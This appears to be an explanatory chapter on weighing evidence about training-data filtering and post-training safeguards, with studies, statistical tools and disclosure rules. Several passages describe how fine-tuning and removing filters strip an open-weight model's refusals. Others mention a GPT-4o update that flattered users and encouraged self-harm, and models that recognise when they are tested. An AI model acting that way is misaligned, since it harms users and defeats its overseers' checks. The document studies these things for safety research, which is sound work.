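The safeguards stop 90% of the unfiltered model's harmful answers. If they had also stopped 90% of the filtered model's, its rate of harmful answers would have been 1.2% instead of 1.9%. The filter and the safeguards evidently prevent many of the same answers.

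If each rate comes from 10,000 prompts, the unfiltered model's true rate with safeguards could be as high as about 2.3%, which is under the 2.5% in the example claim. The results therefore support the claim for a hosted model, where users can only send prompts. Even without filtering, the safeguards keep the harm rate below 2.5% on prompts like those in the test. The results would not support a claim that the rate is below 2%. They also leave some doubt about whether filtering adds anything to the safeguards, since it could raise the rate by as much as 0.3 points or lower it by as much as 0.5.

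The same claim fails for an open-weight model or a hosted service that offers fine-tuning. After harmless fine-tuning, the unfiltered model gives harmful answers 14% of the time, more than five times the stated level. The filtered model's rate is 9%, so filtering is not enough either, but it now lowers the rate by 5 points. A developer who tested the models only with fresh safeguards, before any further fine-tuning, would have missed this difference and concluded that filtering was a waste of effort.

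Ordinary further training is also a fairly mild test of safeguards. Someone who wants harmful answers from an open-weight model can remove the output filter and train the model to stop refusing, so the rates of harmful answers without safeguards also matter. In the image experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, even fine-tuning on safe pictures made every model less safe.

The repeat should also test the model's ordinary abilities. A model that fine-tuning has damaged may produce nonsense, which a judge of harmful answers would probably count as safe.

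### When safety training wears off

Maini and colleagues found much the same pattern in real language models with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained one model on ordinary web data. For the other, they filtered the data, rewrote harmful pages to explain the dangers, and marked unsafe passages with a special tag. They also added educational texts about ethics and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests.

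The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts for which a model produces harmful text. Right after pretraining, the rate was 44% for the ordinary model and 11% for the other. After instruction tuning that included safety examples, both rates were close to zero. Fine-tuning the models on school math problems then raised the rates to 38.8% and 8.4%.

The models differed after the mathematics training, but a test straight after the safety tuning would have shown almost no difference between them. This is strong evidence that pretraining data can affect how long a safeguard lasts, but it does not show that filtering was responsible. To separate the effects of the changes, the researchers built up the pretraining data in steps and repeated the mathematics training at each step.

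| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only text with the safest score | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics texts | 20.0% |

The model trained on only the safest text did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that it had seen too little unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. The 5-point difference may also be chance, since the five uncontaminated image models that Friedrich and colleagues trained differed by almost as much. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence that filtering alone helped.

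Most of the improvement came from adding text about how to handle harmful subjects. As with Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI, the success of this remedy does not show what caused the original 38.8%.

The tags account for the further improvement from 20.0% to 8.4%, perhaps together with a method that uses them as the model writes to discard continuations that seem likely to lead to a tag. Someone running an open-weight model could skip that step, so 20.0% is the more conservative figure for such a model.

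The researchers also tried introducing the tag only during instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, that model's rate was about 30%. They conclude that the tag has to be part of pretraining. That may be right, but the model with the late tag had ordinary pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

### Toxic data that made detoxification easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model might need toxic text to learn to avoid it. They pretrained language models of about a billion parameters on cleaned web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive discussion. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the corpus, while the amount of clean text stayed the same. The researchers trained two models on each mixture.

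Their main safeguard was activation steering. They used probes to find the directions for toxicity in the model's activations, then pushed the activations the opposite way as the model generated text. An automated scorer rated the output from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured the model's loss on ordinary web text, where higher loss means worse prediction. These are the results on ToxiGen, a set of prompts that includes hateful statements about minority groups.

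| Steering | Toxicity, clean data | Loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The 4chan data made the model more toxic without steering. Once steered, though, the model trained on 4chan was much less toxic than the clean one. Adding more than 10% 4chan data weakened this benefit, but the steered models still did better than the clean model.

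The researchers explain the result through entanglement. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal space has dimensions, so some concepts share directions. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, its entanglement is the largest overlap with any other concept,

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j.

An entanglement of 0 means that the model can change a concept without affecting the others, and a value of 1 means that another concept lies along the same line. When a corpus contains little toxic text, the direction for toxicity may overlap with those for more common concepts, and steering against it would then disturb unrelated abilities. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, adding data about a rare feature lowered its entanglement. In the larger models, probes identified toxic text slightly more accurately if the training data had included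 4chan.

Strongly steering a model raises its loss and reduces its general ability, so a fair comparison uses settings with similar losses. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model meet this condition. At these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8. The two were about level on the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, at 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the clean model. With gentler steering, the 4chan model had a small advantage on those prompts too. The benefit is real on these tests, but its size depends on the prompts and on how much general ability the developer is willing to give up.

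The result also depends on the safeguard. After preference training, the toxicity score on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model trained on 10% 4chan data. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the scores were 39.3 and 37.6. Li, Chen and colleagues also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 adversarial prompts. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

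The study did not control for features of 4chan posts other than toxicity. The posts also added slang, arguments and a conversational style, and the models trained on them processed more text in total. Adding the same number of posts from a polite forum would show how much of the benefit comes from the toxic content.

The main experiments did not retest the models after further training. This matters because someone with the weights can switch off the steering, which leaves the 4chan model the more toxic of the two. The results give the developer of a hosted chatbot a reason to keep some toxic text in the training data, but they could give the developer of an open-weight model a reason to remove it.

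*Safety Pretraining* and the 4chan study both found that removing harmful text from the training data does not always make a model safer once safeguards are added. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered model. Li, Chen and colleagues left the 4chan text as it was, while Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful text for *Safety Pretraining* to explain the harm. In the Maini study, the model trained on ordinary web data also looked safe until it received further training, so the 4chan models might lose their advantage in the same way. Fine-tuning them on mathematics problems and repeating the toxicity tests would be an easy way to find out.

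These results concern toxic conduct, so they do not count against filtering out hazardous knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

### The case for relying on later safeguards

For a hosted model, relying on later safeguards can be reasonable because users deal with the finished service. If realistic tests show that the service does little harm, its developer may not need to know what the model would have done without safeguards, or which training documents would have caused it.

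Developers can also change safeguards much faster than training data. Casper and colleagues note that outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Correcting the pretraining data would have required training a new model.

Safeguards are necessary even with filtered data, because filtering does not remove all harm and cannot stop a user from supplying dangerous information in the prompt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm or alert the company. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on isolating the model from the internet. After release, the model's own conduct and the controls around it become more important.

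The benefit of using several safeguards depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. Suppose refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests and an output filter also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, 1% of harmful requests get through both, but if they miss the same requests, 10% do. They are most likely to fail together on subjects that neither safeguard's designers considered. An inventory of the training corpus can reveal such subjects, so it is useful even for a well-protected service.

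The case for relying on later safeguards is much weaker once a model's weights are public. Casper and colleagues point out that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The developer cannot monitor how people use the copies, or recall them if a problem emerges. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this difficult.

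### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

OpenAI faced this problem when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025. Developers had usually tested how often an open model, as released, refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead acted as a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing.

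The researchers first rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on them fell to nearly zero, with little loss of ability. Refusal training alone therefore could not support a claim that the open model's safeguards were sufficient. The remaining question was how much the model could do once it stopped refusing.

The researchers then used OpenAI's training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. On an outside organisation's tests, the two scored about the same on average. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints.

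OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model stayed below the High threshold even after this fine-tuning. The argument for release was therefore mainly that the model was not capable enough to cause severe harm. That argument may have been sound for gpt-oss, but it will not apply to a more capable model. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may eventually cross the threshold.

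The study also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most biology tests, at least one of them already performed about as well as the released version, so the researchers concluded that the release added little risk. They did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, but this probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous, so it does not weaken their conclusion. Many small increases in risk can still add up to a large one, so the researchers recommend measuring the total risk as well as the increase from each release.

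Other limitations could have made the results too reassuring. The researchers gave the model fairly simple tools and had limited specialised training data. They did not test self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's risk framework, because they thought the model was far from the threshold. The study also did not cover more common harms, such as harassment or encouragement of self-harm.

The largest gap for a claim about data is that nobody trained the model on the documents that had been filtered out. OpenAI had filtered the pretraining data for hazardous biology and reduced several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining on the removed documents might have made the model more capable.

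The researchers looked for an effect of halving the datasets by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology tests. The researchers infer from this that the reduction had no substantial effect, and Casper and colleagues cite the study as a case where filtering did not work. Neither conclusion is secure, because two separately developed models differ in many ways besides their biology data. Halving a dataset may also leave plenty for a model to learn from. A direct test would retrain gpt-oss on the full datasets and fine-tune both versions in the same way.

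### Safety cases and evidence about data

A claim that later safeguards are enough could be one step in a safety case, with the inventory and the two-by-two comparison as its evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

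On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending the idea to training itself. It calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats this as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

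The proposal groups its guidelines under technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. It has no separate heading for training data, so an inventory of the pretraining corpus would have to fall under technical safeguards, if it is covered at all. The requirement also applies to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a further proposal to make companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set capability level. The criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the model. Good monitoring might reveal a harmful habit that nobody had thought to test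 for, but the company would still need evidence about the training data to claim that the data caused the habit or that filtering would have prevented it.

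## Reporting what was not measured

Every study of training data leaves some things unmeasured, such as part of the corpus that nobody scanned or a kind of harm that the tests left out. These gaps limit what the study can support, though they don't make it a bad study. To work out those limits, readers need to know why each measurement is missing.

### Five kinds of gap

Evidence may be missing because nobody looked for it, the search was too small to find anything rare, the law forbade the real test, the developer kept the answer private, or no existing method could provide an answer. The example sentences below, which use invented figures, show how an author might report each case.

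| Kind of gap | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Not examined | We did not search the non-English fifth of the corpus for text that encourages self-harm. |
| Below the detection limit | Reviewers found no such text in 30,000 random documents, so it probably makes up less than 0.01% of the corpus, assuming they would have recognised it. |
| Studied through a stand-in | The law forbids us to generate abuse images, so we tested pictures of children wearing glasses. We assume, but cannot check, that the result carries over. |
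| Known but withheld | We measured the share of flagged documents in each source. We gave the figures to an outside auditor but do not publish them, because they would reveal where to find the material. |
| Not measurable with present methods | No current method can show that every possible prompt will fail. We tested six ways of writing prompts, and the result covers only those. |

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to assess whether AI was greatly speeding up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). It stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess the model's alignment (how far its conduct matches what its developers intend). Because METR stated this, readers can tell that the evaluation should not be cited as evidence that the model is well aligned.

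A developer can also run a check without measuring how well it works. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, describes a search for flaws in the tasks used for reinforcement learning. Anthropic found and fixed numerous problems, but it had not quantified how effective the search was and knew that some faulty tasks had still reached training. Without an estimate of the share of flaws the search caught, the number found cannot be used to set an upper limit on the number that remained.

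Anthropic also withheld parts of that document that might help people misuse the model or were commercially sensitive. It said so in the introduction and gave the full text to an internal review team. It planned to show the full text to some external reviewers as well, and to ask all the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. The public cannot see the withheld evidence but knows that it exists and that someone can check it.

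A study can leave things unmeasured for more than one reason. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* used a stand-in because of the law, and it could not test every possible prompt. A change in the law could remove the need for a stand-in, but it would not make it possible to test every prompt.

When a report states why something was not measured, readers can tell what would fill the gap. Researchers can examine more of the corpus, or use a larger sample to lower a detection limit. If figures were withheld, a reviewer needs access to them. If no method exists for measuring something, promising further tests helps little, and the author should narrow the claim instead.

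### Why "no evidence of" is uninformative

A company could truthfully write, "We found no evidence of text encouraging self-harm in our training data," without having looked, after reading a hundred documents, or after searching only for a related category. A spokesperson who had not seen the internal figures could also write it in good faith. Only some of these cases give the reader any reason to think the text is absent.

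How much an empty search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to find the material. Suppose there is an even chance, before the search, that the corpus contains such text. Let d be the probability that the search finds the text if it is there, and assume that the search never raises a false alarm. After an empty search, the chance that the text is there is

(1 − d) / (2 − d).

A paper can report "no evidence of" an effect whether or not anyone looked for it. Suppose the effect had a 50% chance of existing before any search. If nobody looked, the chance is still 50%. If a search that would detect a real effect half the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 33%. If the search would detect it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%.

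The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states, for example, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. To judge this statement, a reader needs to know how many people tried, for how long and with what methods. A sentence such as "Testers spent 500 hours and found none" would be much more useful.

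OpenAI corrected a similar problem in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it on 3 September. It expanded its account of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also told readers to weigh the results against the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and signs that the model can recognise when it is being tested.

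### What papers and system cards disclose

*No Safe Dose* reports one gap in its evidence very well. Friedrich and colleagues warn readers not to take the results as evidence about whether any model produces content that is illegal in any jurisdiction, such as child sexual abuse material or intimate images published without consent. They add that finding out would require a lawful test designed for the purpose and review by qualified experts. They also do not present their results on nudity as a stand-in for illegal images, though they could easily have done so.

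They were less careful about ordinary prompts. Their test was too small to rule out a slight effect, but they reported that there was none.

Developers tend to disclose less about their data than researchers do. Casper and colleagues say that model cards, the documents that accompany released models, often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing the filtering took. They did not count the cards, so their remark does not show how common the omission is. The missing figures made it hard for them to compare filtering studies precisely. Developers can easily count what a filter removes, so they probably know many of these figures and withhold them.

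The GPT-6 Astra card is a recent example. Its section on data and training has only one sentence about the datasets, which states that they were diverse and that OpenAI filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. But the overview claims that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists the composition of the pretraining data among the improvements. This implies a causal claim about training data. To evaluate it, a reader would need to know what changed in the data and how a model without the change behaved.

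Anthropic similarly writes that it trained Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in 2026, on a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. It lists deduplication and classification among its filtering methods. Its 2025 description of Claude 4's training data, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, also begins with a "proprietary mix". Knowing that a developer used a classifier helps little without knowing which categories it covered, what share of the data it flagged, and how much it missed.

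### What disclosure rules ask for

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, a voluntary documentation standard modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. They also say whether any of the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, but a description such as "yes, some web pages contain hate speech" would be an acceptable answer.

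Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* set out the form of this summary in July 2025. According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2025 and is meant to make datasets more transparent, including any copyrighted material in them.

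OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a completed form with no field for the prevalence of any category of harmful content. Providers give the size of their data in very broad ranges, and OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text. The form also covers public datasets, licensed and private data, web crawlers, user data, synthetic data and copyright opt-outs. For illegal content, providers give only a general description of the measures taken. A provider could report prevalence in an optional box for other information about data processing, but OpenAI entered "N/A" there.

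OpenAI says its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers, so a reader cannot tell whether the company used all of these on Astra's data or only some. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin criticises such wording in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), citing Microsoft's "may use" as an example. It also found that xAI's summary for its Grok model did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. A reader cannot tell from this whether xAI took no measures to remove it or took them without reporting them.

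According to AIAL, most providers state that they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but do not name the version. OpenAI's form for Astra also omits it. If providers named the version, outside researchers could measure the prevalence of harmful categories in the same archive, though they would still not know what the provider's filters had removed.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law covers systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must describe the sources, the types and approximate number of data points, the collection dates, and any use of synthetic data. They must also say whether the data include personal information or copyrighted material, and how they cleaned or modified the data.

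| Document | Status | Closest question about harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet for a dataset | Voluntary | Might any of the data be offensive or threatening? |
| EU public summary | Duty since August 2025, enforced since August 2026 | What measures did the provider take to remove illegal content? |
| California AB 2013 | In force since January 2026 | How did the developer clean or modify the data, and why? |

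None of the three requires a developer to report what share of the data falls into any harmful category. Maini and colleagues proposed a Data Safety Report Card that includes such counts, but no law requires it. A developer can therefore meet all of these requirements without reporting a contamination rate.

Compliance with the EU rule is also patchy. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 published summaries and 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have one but apparently do not. AIAL gave the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Pleias, a smaller developer, received an A+ on both for one of its summaries, so the form allows much fuller answers. AIAL notes that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance and that providers risk fines. Enforcement may lead providers to complete the form more fully, but it can't make them report prevalence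 figures, which the form doesn't require.

### Could the unscanned data change the conclusion?

A gap threatens a conclusion only if something that might plausibly be in it would change the result. A worst-case bound tests this by giving the unmeasured part the most unfavourable value that the author cannot reasonably exclude. Let c be the share of the corpus that someone scanned, a the rate of harmful items in that part, and b the unknown rate in the rest. The overall rate is

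p = c × a + (1 − c) × b.

Suppose a developer scans 80% of a corpus and finds that 0.5% of it is harmful. If the other 20% might be harmful at a rate of 5%, the overall rate could be

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%.

That is almost three times the rate in the scanned part. The 5% needs a justification, such as being the highest rate found in any similar scanned source. Without any assumption about the unscanned data, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 20.4%, a range too wide for most purposes.

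The developer can also work backwards from the claim it wants to make, such as that less than 1% of the corpus is harmful. The scanned part contributes 0.4 percentage points, so the claim holds if the unscanned part contributes less than 0.6, which means a harmful rate below 3%. By the rule of three, if 100 randomly chosen items from the unscanned part are all clean, its rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. An afternoon's reading might be enough to support the claim. If one or two of the items were harmful, the developer would need to read more.

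A rate of 1.4% instead of 0.5% makes no difference to a claim that most of the corpus is harmless, but it could matter to a claim about the model's outputs. The curve that Friedrich and colleagues fitted to their image models predicts 19.4% unsafe outputs at 0.5% contamination and 22.4% at 1.4%, on their mostly adversarial prompts. If a similar curve applied to this corpus, the unscanned fifth could add 3 percentage points to the rate of unsafe outputs.

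### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Unrecorded differences between released models can confound comparisons of them. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare people who chose their own exposures. In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result away.

The calculation starts from a risk ratio, RR, which is the rate of the outcome in one group divided by the rate in the other. For a ratio above 1,

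E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Suppose 50 image models trained on heavily contaminated data produce violent images on 30% of test prompts, and 50 trained on cleaner data do so on 20%. The risk ratio is 1.5, and the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.4. A confounder associated with both the data and the outcome by a risk ratio of about 2.4 each could account for the whole difference.

Suppose the confounder is haste, and hurried companies made all 50 of the models with contaminated data but only 21 of the other 50, a ratio of about 2.4. Suppose also that, whatever data they use, hurried companies' models produce violent images 30% of the time and other companies' models do so 12.7% of the time, again a ratio of about 2.4. The models with contaminated data then average 30% and the others 20%, so haste alone would produce the observed difference.

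A confounder with a weaker link to either the data or the outcome would need a stronger link to the other. If haste only doubled the rate of violent images, it would have to be three times as common among the models with contaminated data. Authors should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If the interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.2 to 1.9, a confounder with both ratios at about 1.7 would be enough to move its lower end to 1.

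An E-value of 2.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how much real differences between models affect the outcome. In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, a model with a safety-trained text encoder gave 9.6% unsafe outputs, and one with the standard encoder gave 25.3% after fine-tuning on attractive pictures. Neither had any flagged images in its pretraining data, yet the rates differ by a factor of 2.6. Ordinary design choices can therefore have a large enough effect to explain a risk ratio of 1.5, if they are also much more common among models with contaminated data.

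The E-value can be misleading when there are only two models. OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. A ratio of 2 gives an E-value of 3.4, but this doesn't show that better pretraining data was responsible, because every other change between the two models coincides exactly with the change in data. A new method of grading answers during reinforcement learning could explain the whole result if it halved the flags by itself.

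The E-value also deals only with confounding. It does not account for a biased judge, a detector that makes more mistakes on one group's data, or a sample of models chosen because they fit the argument. Nobody can calculate it for contamination in released models until developers publish their contamination rates.

### Rewriting an overclaimed paragraph

Here is an invented announcement from a company that makes an image generator.

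> Our model is safe because we trained it on clean data. A scan of the corpus found no evidence of significant violent content. Models trained on dirtier data produce violent images 50% more often, which proves that clean data prevents harm. The model cannot produce illegal content.

The company scanned only 80% of its corpus. It offers as proof the comparison of 100 released models described earlier, which cannot separate the effect of the data from other differences between the companies. The last sentence is about something the company could not lawfully test in full. The following version reports the same work accurately.

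> We scanned 80% of our corpus with a classifier, which flagged 0.5% of the images as violent. We did not scan the remaining 20%, which consists of video stills. If 5% of those were violent, the overall rate would be 1.4%, and we have not ruled out a higher one. We have not measured how many violent images the classifier misses. Among 100 released models, those trained on more heavily contaminated data produced violent images 1.5 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.9). An unrecorded difference between the companies could explain this if it were associated with both contamination and violent output by a ratio of about 2.4 each. We did not retrain any model to test whether the data was the cause. We cannot legally test whether our model can generate child sexual abuse images, and we did not test a stand-in, so we can draw no conclusion about that risk. We have given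 an outside auditor a list of the sources with the most flagged images, but we do not publish it because it would help people find the images.
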